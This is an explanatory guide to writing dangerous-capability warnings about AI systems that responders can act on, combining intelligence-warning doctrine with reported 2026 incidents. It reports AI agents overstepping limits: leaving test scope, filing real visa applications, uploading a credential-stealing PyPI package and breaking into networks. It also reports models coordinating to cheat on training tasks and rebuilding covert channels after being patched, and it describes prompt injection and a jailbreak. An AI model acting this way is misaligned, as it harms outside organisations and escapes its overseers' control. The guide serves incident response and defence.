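# How to write a dangerous-capability warning that responders can act on

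## What a dangerous-capability warning is and who receives it

A dangerous-capability warning is a message in which one person or organisation tells another that an AI system can do, or has already done, something that could cause serious harm. AI developers, government testing bodies and outside security researchers all send such warnings. The harm might come from a person who uses the system to break into a computer network, or from an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a web browser) that goes beyond what its operator set it to do.

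A message is a warning if it concerns harm that could still happen or is still going on, and if it goes to someone who could prevent or limit that harm. A company that posts test scores on its website has not warned anyone until the scores reach a particular recipient with the authority or means to respond. Even then, the recipient may believe the warning but do nothing because it doesn't help them decide what to do. A warning is actionable when it contains enough information for the recipient to choose a response in the time available.

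### Evaluation results and incident reports

Warnings about AI systems come mainly from evaluations of what a system could do and from incident reports about what it has done.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a system can do something that could cause serious harm, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a network. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs evaluations at set intervals to look for "warning signs of increased catastrophic risks". Some developers also decide in advance how they will respond to a bad result. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes these frontier safety policies, which pair tests before release with tiers of planned safeguards. According to the paper, Chinese authorities are extending a four-phase emergency framework (prevent, warn, respond, recover) to advanced AI but have yet to work out concrete mechanisms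 for the first two phases. The paper finds that frontier safety policies closely match those two phases and suggests them as a model for the missing mechanisms.

An incident report describes something an AI system has already done, or that someone has already used it to do. It shows that the system would do such a thing to a real target, which most evaluations leave in doubt. But it often gives no rate. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, described four kinds of unintended action by Claude models on real websites and servers. As Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, the company did not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it had reviewed or the share of runs affected. Readers therefore could not tell whether to expect such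 actions once in a hundred runs or once in a million.

A test can itself cause an incident, in which case the same runs supply both kinds of evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of the 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

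That is about one run in five, which is useful to anyone planning to run the same model with internet access and without safeguards. Readers can infer little from it about models that the public uses with safeguards in place. The figure is also nearly useless to the organisations the model affected, which need to know what it did to them, so a single exercise can call for two different warnings.

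### Control incidents, near-misses and cybersecurity incidents

The US has had an official vocabulary for incidents since October 2026, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. The agencies use the current administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI), which does not imply any particular level of ability. They define an "SI agent" as a system that can take in information, interact with an environment and act autonomously towards a specified goal, so ordinary AI agents qualify.

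NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The relevant measures are those that set the scope of the task or keep humans able to oversee it, and they may be implicit. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversary directed it. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent follows them, which is called prompt injection, the agencies treat the agent's resulting actions as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident.

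An event can meet the formal definition even if it harms nobody outside the developer. When the NSA (2026) announced the guidance, it described control incidents more loosely, as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". If an agent switches off its own monitoring inside a sealed test network, the event meets the formal definition, but one could argue that it doesn't meet the looser one. The formal definition is better for warnings because it includes cases like this, where people have a chance to act before the agent reaches anyone else.

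A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An agent trying to reach an outside website and being blocked by a network filter is a plausible example. Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that such events should be collected because they can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident reveals what failed once.

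The definition of a cybersecurity incident is older, and the agencies take it from federal law and earlier NIST guidance. It covers an event that actually or imminently jeopardises, without lawful authority, the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. It also covers violations, or imminent threats of violation, of law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable-use policies.

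A control incident is one that an AI system causes, while a cybersecurity incident is one that targets a system or a body of information, so one event can be both. During a hacking test that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers download Python software. The Decoder reports that 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package, and that its hidden code stole a security company's credentials, which the model then used to get into more of the company's infrastructure. This was a control incident for Anthropic, whose model caused it, and a cybersecurity incident for the security company, whose network was the target.

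Either kind of incident can also happen without the other. NIST, NSA and CISA mention agents that make unauthorised payments, move physical machinery or contact outsiders without permission, none of which has to involve a break-in. A human thief who uses a stolen password causes a cybersecurity incident that involves no AI. The distinction matters to anyone writing a warning because the source and the target usually belong to different people. The operator of the source can stop the agent, while the owner of the target can only try to block its access.

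"Incident" on its own is broader than any of these terms. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces the findings of a May workshop with more than 400 participants, uses it for both attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

### The visa applications

One of the cases behind Anthropic's October disclosure shows how the definitions work. Anthropic had set a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy would not load, and according to Hoefer, the model submitted the real form on the State Department's live website instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications. A State Department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, that the model filed one application in May and 19 in August, all through the publicly available form. The department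 processed none of them, and the official said that nobody had compromised or hacked its systems.

The case fits the definition of a control incident fairly well. No one told the model to use the live site, and no attacker was involved. The task was limited to the practice environment, and the model left it. The word "significant" in the definition leaves room for dispute. Anthropic judged that the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, spoke of "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". The agencies have left severity scoring for future work, so the definition can't be used to choose between these descriptions.

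Hoefer thinks the event was not a conventional intrusion, and that seems right under the first half of the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, since the official reported no compromise of the department's systems. The second half is broader, and someone who took "fraudulent" literally could argue that the applications broke the law or the site's terms of use. A sender does not have to settle this before writing to the department, because "Our model submitted 20 applications through your public form" is clear whether or not the event was also a cybersecurity incident.

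As a warning, though, the disclosure came late. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and contacted the State Department on 8 October. By then, the activity had stopped and the most recent application was more than five weeks old. The department could still search its records for similar submissions and reconsider what checks the form needs, but it could have done much more in May, after the first application and before the other 19.

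### Who receives a warning, and what each recipient can do

A developer's leadership can quickly delay a model, restrict it or change how the company tests it, but it cannot repair another organisation's servers. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cyber tests on 23 July 2026 and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, after finding runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. In October it cut live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. A developer can also restrict a model before any incident. Anthropic had warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model and held it back from wide release, the Miami Herald reported, and on 9 June it released a public version, Fable 5, with added cybersecurity safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized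 actions* (2026) describes similar steps at Anthropic and OpenAI, including releasing models to selected partners first and pausing some training, but notes that neither company is stopping.

Governments can coordinate a response among many organisations. They can also compel a developer that declines to act, which is a powerful but imprecise measure. The US government used this power in June 2026, after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards. According to an administration official in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the claim alarmed officials, who tried to get Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models. When that failed, the Commerce Secretary placed Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls. The order barred access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Fortune (2026) reported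 that Anthropic saw no way to comply except to disable both models for all users. The company called the matter a misunderstanding, but the jailbreak claim had led to every customer losing access within hours of the order.

The coordinating role is less developed. After the visa disclosure, the Super Intelligence Force told developers that notifying the government of incidents is "not optional", but Curi and colleagues found no mention of penalties or enforcement in its statement. The task force has since put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

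Often only the owner of a system that an agent has attacked, or could attack, can patch or disconnect it. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, which stopped new downloads. In another case in Anthropic's October report, a basic software flaw let Claude run commands on a university's server, and it was up to the university to fix it. The owner therefore needs technical detail that would be dangerous to publish. Anthropic notified each government agency involved but did not name the affected organisations in its published report, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

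Finally, affected third parties can check for damage. PyPI could take the package down, but only the people responsible for the 15 machines that had already run it could clean those machines, and they had to know there was something to look for. A warning may be the only sign these recipients get that anything happened. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the organisations affected by the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July had detected the intrusions before hearing of them, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach one.

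An organisation can hold more than one of these positions. The State Department owned the website, was also the affected party, and is part of the government that now demands the reports. It is also not always clear who should act. NIST lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as an issue that still needs clarifying. A sender who cannot tell which recipient has the power to act may have to write to several, and the same text will rarely suit all of them.

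### What the warning should state

Whoever the recipient is, the sender should state four things, each of which supports a decision.

- The mechanism is the sequence of steps by which the capability or event would lead to harm, and it lets the recipient decide which step to block.
- The affected assets are the people, systems, organisations or services that the harm would reach, and knowing them lets the recipient decide what to protect or inspect first.
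- The timescale lets the recipient decide whether to check the claim before acting or to act at once.
- Confidence, meaning how good the evidence and reasoning are, helps the recipient decide how costly a response the warning can justify.

A useful warning to the security company whose credentials the Claude model stole would explain that the company's scanner had installed a package the model had uploaded to PyPI, and that hidden code in the package had taken the credentials (the mechanism). It would name the infrastructure the model had entered with them (the assets) and add that the credentials would keep working until someone changed them (the timescale). It would also state that the evidence was a transcript of the model's own actions, which is much stronger than a suspicion (the confidence). The staff could then change the credentials first and investigate afterwards. A warning that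 said only "An AI model has uploaded malware to PyPI" would have been true, but the staff might not have realised that their company was affected.

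## Starting from the decision the recipient has to make

The mechanism, affected assets, timescale and confidence help only if they bear on a decision the recipient can make, so the sender has to identify that decision before writing. US intelligence agencies have worked on this problem since the early Cold War, when they set up specialist staff to watch for signs of surprise attack. Their doctrine concerns armies and terrorists, but its readers were in much the same position as an AI developer or tester today, because they knew about a danger that someone else had to act on.

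### A warning has to reach someone who can act

*Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) treats it as an axiom that "warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker", who must also know that it was a warning. The book also describes how analysts can think they have given a warning when they haven't. Grabo spent three decades as a warning analyst for the US government and wrote the book in the early 1970s as a classified textbook.

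Some intelligence analysts put the alarming sentence deep inside a long report, where an official with time for one paragraph will never see it. Others write that an adversary could attack if it chose to. Grabo thinks this wording can reassure readers, because it implies that the adversary has not decided, even when most of the evidence suggests that it has. Editors and other agencies may also add so many qualifications that the original meaning disappears. After a crisis, an agency will sometimes collect such phrases from its old publications to show how well it did. An AI developer that mentioned a dangerous test result once, far into a long technical document, could later cite that mention for the same purpose.

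Grabo also holds that a warning has failed if nobody acts on it when action was needed, and uses the Korean War as an example. US forces first detected Chinese troops in Korea around 26 October 1950. On 15 November the interagency committee that judged enemy intentions reached a conclusion that Grabo considers a substantial warning of major Chinese intervention, though it could have been clearer. Nobody ordered the US and allied forces to halt their advance towards the Yalu river or to prepare defences, and China launched a massive offensive on 26 November. According to Grabo, no one can say who read the committee's judgment or how many believed it. A single staff officer could have changed the course of events by convincing General MacArthur in time, whatever analysts in Washington concluded.

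This is too harsh as a way of assigning blame, since an analyst cannot order an army to stop. It is more useful as advice on writing, because it makes the analyst ask who could give the order. In November 1950 that was MacArthur, and a judgment addressed to the government in general was much less useful than one that persuaded him would have been.

### Tactical and strategic warning

The decision also depends on what kind of danger the sender has found. Davis (2003), in a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, distinguishes tactical from strategic warning. Tactical warning concerns a specific event. Analysts try to find out who will attack, what they will attack, when and how, so that officials can stop or weaken the attack. Strategic warning concerns a change in the level or character of a danger, and comes well before anyone has signs of a particular attack. It is general and rests mostly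 on inference, but it can help officials decide which of many plausible threats to prepare for.

Other writers use the terms differently. For Grabo, tactical warning strictly means that the attacking forces are already moving towards the target, so it is a matter for front-line commanders and radar operators. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, finds that definitions of the terms often contradict one another and would phase the terms out, preferring to name the functions of warning. One function, "explicit warning", is to communicate persuasively with the people who have the authority and responsibility to act. Proctor's objection is fair, but Davis's version suits AI warnings well because it divides them by the decision they support.

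The warning to the security company about its stolen credentials would be tactical. The UK AI Security Institute's results for Mythos 5 could serve as a strategic warning to another laboratory that plans similar tests. That laboratory has no attack to stop, but it can cut internet access or add monitoring before testing begins. Evaluation results mostly suit strategic warnings, because the tester seldom knows who will misuse a model, when, or against whom. If the sender writes a strategic warning as though an attack were coming, the recipient may spend a week looking for an attacker, find none, and set the warning aside without preparing.

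### Limiting damage, and the example of 11 September 2001

Davis thinks agencies should judge warning by how much damage it helps avoid rather than by how well analysts predicted events. No intelligence service can penetrate every plot, and attackers learn from earlier attempts, so some attacks will always come as a surprise, but officials can still prepare for them. Davis compares them to a homeowner who cannot know when a burglar will come but can put up lights to deter one, fit better locks to keep one out, and install an alarm so that one who gets in grabs something and runs. Davis also cites scholars who argue that good preparations without a specific warning limit damage better than a specific warning with poor preparations.

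It follows that analysts should pick their subjects more by how much damage a threat could do than by how likely it is, and that a vague warning can be a good one. If a hospital network learns that AI models can now find flaws in its software faster than its staff can fix them, it can decide to hire more staff without knowing who the attacker is. The weakness of Davis's standard is that nobody can observe damage that did not happen, so an analyst could claim credit for any quiet year, whereas predictions are easier to check.

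The attacks of 11 September 2001 are Davis's main example of warning without enough protection. Davis reads the public record as showing that, in the months beforehand, intelligence agencies told officials clearly and often that the likelihood of a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States was high and rising. Many responsible officials were convinced that the country had become more vulnerable. Davis concludes that strategic warning was "given", "received" and "believed", while acknowledging that people tend to overestimate their own foresight after a disaster. Yet the government did not take protective measures on the scale the warning called for.

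Davis reports that some observers call this an "inconvenient warning". Officials accepted the threat at one level but did not commit to the judgment as they might have to one of their own, and they were unwilling to accept the political and economic consequences of acting on it. Before the attacks, policy officials had also complained that regular warning reports did not adequately reflect the "wrenching shift in defensive resources" that taking them seriously would require.

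Adding a list of possible responses to the warnings would not have been enough. By Davis's account, government and private studies had already begun to recommend tougher screening of air passengers, closer cooperation between intelligence and police agencies, and stricter enforcement of immigration law, yet officials still did not act. Davis says that the security agencies, including intelligence, failed to come up with measures that were both appropriate and affordable. A sender can help by saying what each option would cost and which is the cheapest that would still do some good.

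### Where a warning can fail

Calling 11 September a warning failure or a success hides most of this. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) proposes grading a warning on three dimensions, each on a five-step scale from full success to complete failure, and applies the scheme to three cases.

| Dimension | What it covers | Russian interference in the 2016 US election | EU warnings before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | Covid-19 in the UK |
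|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | Whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time | Full success | Moderate success/failure | Significant failure |
| Process | Whether the warning reached people able to act, in time | Significant failure | Near success | Complete failure |
| Political | Whether those people took it seriously and considered acting | Moderate success/failure | Significant failure | Significant failure |

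The grades vary most in the 2016 case. In 2014 Dutch intelligence got inside the network of Cozy Bear, a hacking group linked to Russian intelligence. The Dutch told the NSA in 2015, and the NSA told the FBI that summer. US agencies therefore knew early that the group had broken into the computers of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), and they had correctly identified who was behind it.

The FBI agent who received the case was too busy to follow it up at once. In September he called the DNC's switchboard and asked for its cybersecurity team. The DNC had none, so the operator put him through to a general help desk. In a later call he told an employee about the hack, but the employee doubted that he worked for the FBI and wrote a short memo that alarmed nobody. A stronger FBI warning, that a DNC computer was sending information to Russia, did not reach the organisation's leaders either.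 The DNC began to cooperate fully in June 2016, nine months after the first call. In July WikiLeaks published 20,000 emails.

The CIA did not brief the White House on President Putin's role until August. Ikani finds that the Obama administration was receptive, but officials debated what to do without reaching a decision, and they treated the hacking as separate from the wider dispute with Russia. The agencies had also been reluctant to speak publicly about the intrusions because they wanted to keep their evidence secret.

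"Full success" seems a generous grade for the analysis. Ikani shows that the agencies knew about the break-in and who was responsible, but does not show that anyone in 2015 foresaw the publication of stolen emails. The grades are also one scholar's judgment of cases chosen partly because they vary across the dimensions. Still, the scheme makes it easier to see what needs fixing. Better analysis would have helped the DNC little, because its leaders needed a call from someone whose identity they could verify.

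Ikani and Davis partly disagree about how warnings about terrorists were received in 2001. Ikani, drawing on earlier work by Charles Parker and Eric Stern, says that decision-makers had put missile defence at the centre of their security policy and were not receptive to the warnings. Davis says decision-makers believed the warnings, but not strongly enough to pay for protection.

### What cyber defenders need from reports

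Two groups of researchers reported in 2026 on interviews with people who handle security reports for a living. Each group interviewed 15 people.

In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) developed a checklist for a language model to use when grading reports from security operations centres, the teams that investigate alerts on an organisation's systems. They took candidate items from 13 public guidelines, then asked practitioners from eight organisations what makes a report good. Most of the organisations had no written criteria, but experienced staff tended to judge reports in similar ways. The researchers turned the answers into 11 criteria, four of which concern decisions. A report should give a clear conclusion, including whether the alert is genuine and how urgent it is. It should also propose concrete next actions in order of priority, explain the effect on the customer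 or business, and suit the reader's role and knowledge.

One interviewee with 17 years in the field said that reports often just list the IP addresses that communicated, so recipients have to investigate again to learn where those systems are and what they do. Another wanted to know whether each action was mandatory or something to do if resources allowed. A third stressed that a team should state what it had analysed and where its responsibility ended, so that the next team could take over quickly.

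The researchers all work for Panasonic, and some interviewees came from Panasonic or its partner companies. The criteria are also hard to apply consistently. When a practitioner and one of the researchers separately checked ten real reports against the checklist, their judgments matched on only a little over 60% of the items.

The other study, *From Evidence to Decisions* by Raynor, Shrestha and colleagues, is based on interviews with managers, analysts, technicians and developers from three government organisations that respond to intrusions and search networks for hidden ones. The interviewees stressed finding out early whom to talk to and who owns which action, and one called the people on the network a bigger obstacle than the technology. They said a report has to make clear the impact, urgency and next steps, in less technical language as it moves up the chain of command. One said that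 using the recipient's own terms did more than anything else to build credibility.

The participants had mixed feelings about templates. Templates save teams from rebuilding the same products from scratch for every commander, but one participant warned that analysts may stop looking for anything the template doesn't cover. Another wanted standard modules that a team could swap in and out as the mission changed. That seems a sensible compromise for AI warnings too, since two recipients may have little in common.

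Raynor and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, that how they chose participants limits how far the results generalise, and that participants may have held back because their work is so sensitive. The interviewees also mostly produce reports, so they were partly describing what they think their leaders want. Neither group tested whether reports with these features led to faster or better responses, and neither studied warnings about AI systems. But a company's researchers and a study of government teams reported much the same requests, so these are less likely to reflect the habits of one workplace.

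### Whether the sender should advise on the response

An old objection to requests for next actions is that an analyst who recommends a response gains a stake in it and may start describing the danger in whatever way best supports the recommendation. Readers who suspect this will discount the evidence too. A practitioner who reviewed Okada and colleagues' draft checklist made the related point that a security operations centre's role is to provide an assessment, not to prescribe concrete responses. The researchers reworded several items after the review, and their final list treats response actions as optional.

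Davis answers the objection by having analysts "identify and evaluate" the possible responses and officials "recommend and choose". An analyst may write what tougher passenger screening would cost and which kinds of attack it would stop, but not that the government should adopt it. Davis meant this to replace an older doctrine that kept analysts away from policy altogether. Davis accepts that officials can bend analysis to suit themselves, citing Vietnam in the 1960s and Central America in the 1980s. But Davis also cites a 1996 commission on US intelligence, which found that analysts failed more often because they had too little contact with officials and were ignored than because close contact had politicised their work.

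Evaluating options is harder to separate from recommending one than Davis suggests. If an analyst describes one option as cheap and effective and two others as expensive and doubtful, readers can tell which one the analyst favours. Leaving an option off the list also influences the choice. The sender can still follow Davis's rule by tying each action to a purpose. "To stop further logins, change these credentials first" gives the staff an order of work, as the interviewees wanted, and lets them decide whether stopping the logins is worth the disruption.

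AI developers are also seldom neutral to begin with. After the reported jailbreak of Mythos, for example, Anthropic stood to lose money from either a paused release or export controls. A company in that position can still evaluate the options, and may understand them better than anyone else. It should include the options that would hurt it and state its interest, so that the recipient can take that interest into account.

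### Acting on ambiguous warning

A recipient who knows the options may still want to wait until the evidence is clear. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) argues that military planners should stop counting on getting clear evidence. In theory, they get ambiguous warning as an enemy's preparations become visible, and unambiguous warning in the last days, when it is clear that war will begin. Copple once watched a group of US officers try for more than 90 minutes to define an unambiguous warning and end up disagreeing more than when they started.

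Israel's experience before the Yom Kippur War of October 1973 shows the danger. Israel expected 48 hours of unambiguous warning, in which it could call up its reserves. Its military intelligence assumed that Egypt would open any war by bombing Israeli airfields, so it watched the Egyptian air force. Egypt had instead decided to send ground troops across the Suez Canal. It had held exercises near the canal every year since the late 1960s, which made troop movements there look normal. Just before the attack, it announced that it had released 20,000 reservists. Israel's senior commanders realised on 5 October that the troop movements were not an exercise. They called up part of the reserves on the morning of 6 October, the day the war began, although they had planned to do so at least two days before any war.

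Copple concludes that plans should work even when the warning is ambiguous, using what is known about an adversary's posture and readiness. But the main cases are Yom Kippur and Pearl Harbor, where the attack did come. Copple does not count the ambiguous signs that led to nothing, so readers cannot tell from the article how often acting on such signs would be worthwhile, given the harm false alarms do. Before the Yom Kippur attack, Israeli leaders were waiting for better evidence, but Ikani adds that they were also reluctant to mobilise, partly because it would damage the economy and might encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war.

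How much evidence a recipient needs should depend on the action they are considering. Anthropic had only ambiguous evidence when it stopped its cyber evaluations in July 2026, but it could restart them later without losing much. An order that disables a model for every customer should require much more evidence. If a recipient says the evidence isn't good enough yet, the sender should ask what evidence would be enough and whether it could be obtained before the harm occurs.

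### What to settle before drafting

The sender can now answer four questions before writing anything else. For example, Claude ran commands on the university server through a software flaw. Suppose the flaw is still open and the developer is about to contact the university.

1. **Who is the recipient?** It should be the person who can take the server offline or order someone else to, perhaps the head of IT security. If the developer cannot tell who that is, it should telephone and ask, and give the university a way to verify the caller. A message to a general help desk may go the way of the FBI's call to the DNC.
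2. **What does the recipient have to decide?** The developer should write this as a question that the recipient could answer today, such as "Do we take the server offline before we have fixed the flaw?" "Should we be concerned?" is too vague, because neither answer tells anyone what to do.
3. **What are the options?** Disconnecting the server would stop outsiders from using the flaw but would interrupt everyone who relies on the machine. Limiting access to the university's own network would keep it running for most staff, though someone inside could still exploit it. Leaving it online until a fix is ready would cause the least disruption and the most exposure. The developer probably does not know what the server is for, so it should say that it cannot estimate the cost of an interruption.
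4. **What does waiting cost?** Until the university acts, anyone else who finds the flaw can run commands too, and the server may overwrite the logs that would show whether someone already has. If waiting would cost little, the developer should say that as well, so that the university can check the claim first.

The developer can also use the answers to decide what to leave out. The university needs the server's address, the commands Claude ran and when it ran them. The model's scores on hacking tests belong in a separate message, to a government or a company executive who is deciding whether to restrict the model.

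## Stating the mechanism and what it could affect

Even governments and executives who want test scores can seldom tell from a score alone what to protect. By 2025, AI models were outperforming 94% of expert virologists on one large benchmark. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, points out that this benchmark measures knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. A health ministry that received only the 94% figure could stockpile vaccines, inspect laboratories, or press companies that make DNA to order to check their customers more carefully, but it would have no basis for choosing among these options.

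An AI model can also greatly improve people's results on one test while giving them little or no help with the next step towards harm. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes two studies of people without expert training. In one, people using an advanced AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. (If one in ten had succeeded with the internet, about one in three would have succeeded with the model, which is less than 4.7 times as many.) The other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a multi-stage task. A trial of that size could miss a modest effect, and its models date from mid-2025, so today's may help more. But a ministry that heard only about the first study might think that the laboratory work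 had become easy too.

### The chain from capability to harm

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), in its guide for newcomers to AI testing, defines a dangerous capability as one that "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". This definition also works well for warnings. The guide pictures the pathway as a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The gate's height represents how hard it is to reach, not how bad the harm would be. The rungs are the actor's skills, money, materials and access. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, and AI can add more, so a novice and a state weapons programme can use the same model and end up at very different distances from the gate.

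Someone who cannot obtain a necessary material is stuck however many questions a model answers. The ladder picture is misleading here because it suggests that enough rungs of any kind will get the actor to the top. A sender should name each thing the actor still lacks instead of describing the actor as "closer" to causing harm.

CSIS lists six things for an evaluation to establish, which a sender can treat as questions:

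1. What is the harmful outcome, and at what point does it become feasible?
2. Who is the actor, and what does that actor already have?
3. Which bottleneck does the model remove or weaken?
4. How much does this change the speed, scale, reliability or concealment of the harm, or the expertise it requires?
5. Which human interventions and physical constraints remain?
6. Could the same capability also strengthen the defence?

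The sender can use the answers to set out a causal chain: the actor, what the actor can already do, the obstacle that AI removes, the human and physical obstacles that remain, and the harm. The size of the change belongs next to the obstacle that AI removes. The answer about defence may suggest an action for the recipient, such as finding its own weaknesses with the same model before the actor does.

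### Turning a score into a chain

In this invented example, a developer wants to warn the security director of a group of 12 hospitals. The developer's unreleased model has completed 18 of 25 exercises in which it started with an ordinary employee's login on a simulated network and had to gain administrator access. The previous model completed 6.

| Link | What the warning would state | Basis |
|---|---|---|
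| Actor | Criminal groups that extort money from hospitals | Police and industry reports |
| What the actor can already do | Obtain stolen employee logins and collect ransoms | Police and industry reports |
| Obstacle that AI removes | The need for a skilled intruder to turn an employee's login into an administrator's | The test: 18 of 25 exercises, up from 6 |
| Obstacles that remain | The groups do not have the model; hospital staff may notice an intruder; offline backups would limit the damage | The developer's knowledge of who has access; assumptions about the hospitals |
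| Harm | Hospitals lose access to patient records and have to turn ambulances away | Assumption, which the hospitals can check |

The score is evidence for only one link. The developer has to draw the other links from other sources, and should mark which are assumptions. For instance, no staff monitored the simulated network, so the test could not show whether a real security team would catch the model.

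With the whole chain, the director can choose where to break it, which would not have been possible from "18 of 25" alone. The hospitals could require a second proof of identity at login, so that a stolen password is not enough. They could also tighten controls on administrator accounts or check that the backups are offline. Training employees to spot suspicious emails would help less, because in this chain the criminals already have a login.

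The chain depends on the actor. A foreign intelligence service already employs skilled intruders, so it would mainly gain the ability to attack more hospitals at once. A teenager with no stolen login still couldn't complete the first step. If the director would defend against all these actors in the same way, one chain is enough, and the developer should base it on the actor who gains most.

### How the cause changes the responder's job

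Responders also need to know whether a person directed the harm. When someone deliberately uses a model to harm a victim, the developer can close that person's account and look for others they control. The victim should expect another attempt, perhaps with a different company's model.

If an outsider rather than the user manipulates the system, for example by planting instructions in a document that an agent reads, the user may be another victim. Closing the user's account would do little good, because other agents could still open the document. Responders have to find the document, remove it and check which systems have already read it.

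When an agent takes an action that nobody told it to take, there is no one to ban or arrest. The operator has to stop the agent, keep its logs, look for other agents with similar tasks, and find out what in the task or the training led to the behaviour.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, after OpenAI had treated earlier signs of trouble as ordinary security holes. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI had accidentally given models impossible tasks during training. Weeks before the break-in, the models used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI noticed when this caused an outage, patched the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training. Within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the attacks on OpenAI's systems and Hugging Face. The Philadelphia Inquirer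 (2026) reported that OpenAI has since said it could have reacted sooner.

A patch closes one route, but these agents still had the same training and, as far as the timeline shows, the same kinds of task. A company can do little against a human intruder except keep closing routes, but OpenAI could also have changed the agents' tasks. Describing the first episode as "agents exploited a flaw in shared storage" would have led engineers to fix the storage, while "agents with impossible tasks are cooperating to cheat" would have given them a reason to stop the training run.

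The organisation under attack needs to know the cause less urgently. Hugging Face had to establish what the intruders had touched, regardless of who or what had sent them, and CSIS notes that the company used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Often the sender doesn't know the cause yet, and a wrong guess could send the responders looking for a criminal who does not exist. In a first warning, the sender can write, "Our agent entered your network, and we do not know whether anyone directed it."

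### Listing the affected assets

The chain ends in harm to something, and the recipient needs to know what. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) mentions hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure among the likely targets. An open letter to thousands of organisations can hardly be more specific, but a hospital that reads it learns only that hospitals are among the likely targets and still has to work out which of its systems to protect first.

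For the invented hospital group, the developer and the security director could make that list together by answering five questions.

- Who owns each asset? The hospitals may control their own administrator accounts while an outside company runs the laboratory system. The company then needs a warning too.
- How many are there? A team can check 40 administrator accounts by hand in a day, but would need software to check 4,000.
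- How exposed are they? An account that accepts logins from anywhere on the internet is easier to reach than one that works only from a particular room.
- How replaceable are they? Staff can change a password in a minute. They may never be able to recreate a patient's records if the only copy is gone.
- What depends on them? If the ambulance service uses the hospitals' computers to find free beds, an attack could delay patients who were never going to those hospitals.

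The developer will know few of these answers. It can state which type of account the model gained control of and leave the director to count such accounts and trace what relies on them. It should not fill the gaps with a phrase like "all hospital systems", because the director cannot protect everything first.

### When nobody can make a list

This method suits cyber warnings because computers leave records. If a flaw affects one version of a program, the maker may know who its customers are, and each customer can search its own machines for that version. Hersman adds that cyberattacks are common and fairly predictable, and that organisations already have structures for sharing information about them.

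In biology, examples of misuse are rare, and Hersman finds no established mechanism for government and the AI industry to share information. The assets at risk are also harder to identify. An infectious disease could put nearly everyone at risk, and people are not assets that anyone owns or can replace. A tester who has measured a model's knowledge of virology cannot say which city or hospital would see the first cases.

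A sender can more usefully list the steps where digital instructions have to become physical material, such as ordering synthetic DNA. CSIS recommends screening both the customers and the genetic sequences in these orders, though it notes that the US government has not finished an update to its screening framework that was due in August 2025. Responders can identify and contact the companies that take the orders, which they can't do with the future victims of an epidemic.

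A warning should also specify which kinds of actors could use the capability. CSIS describes work in which researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that kill bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. This took expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening. A warning based on this work should therefore concern well-equipped laboratories and insiders who already have such resources, and should not suggest that novices can do the same.

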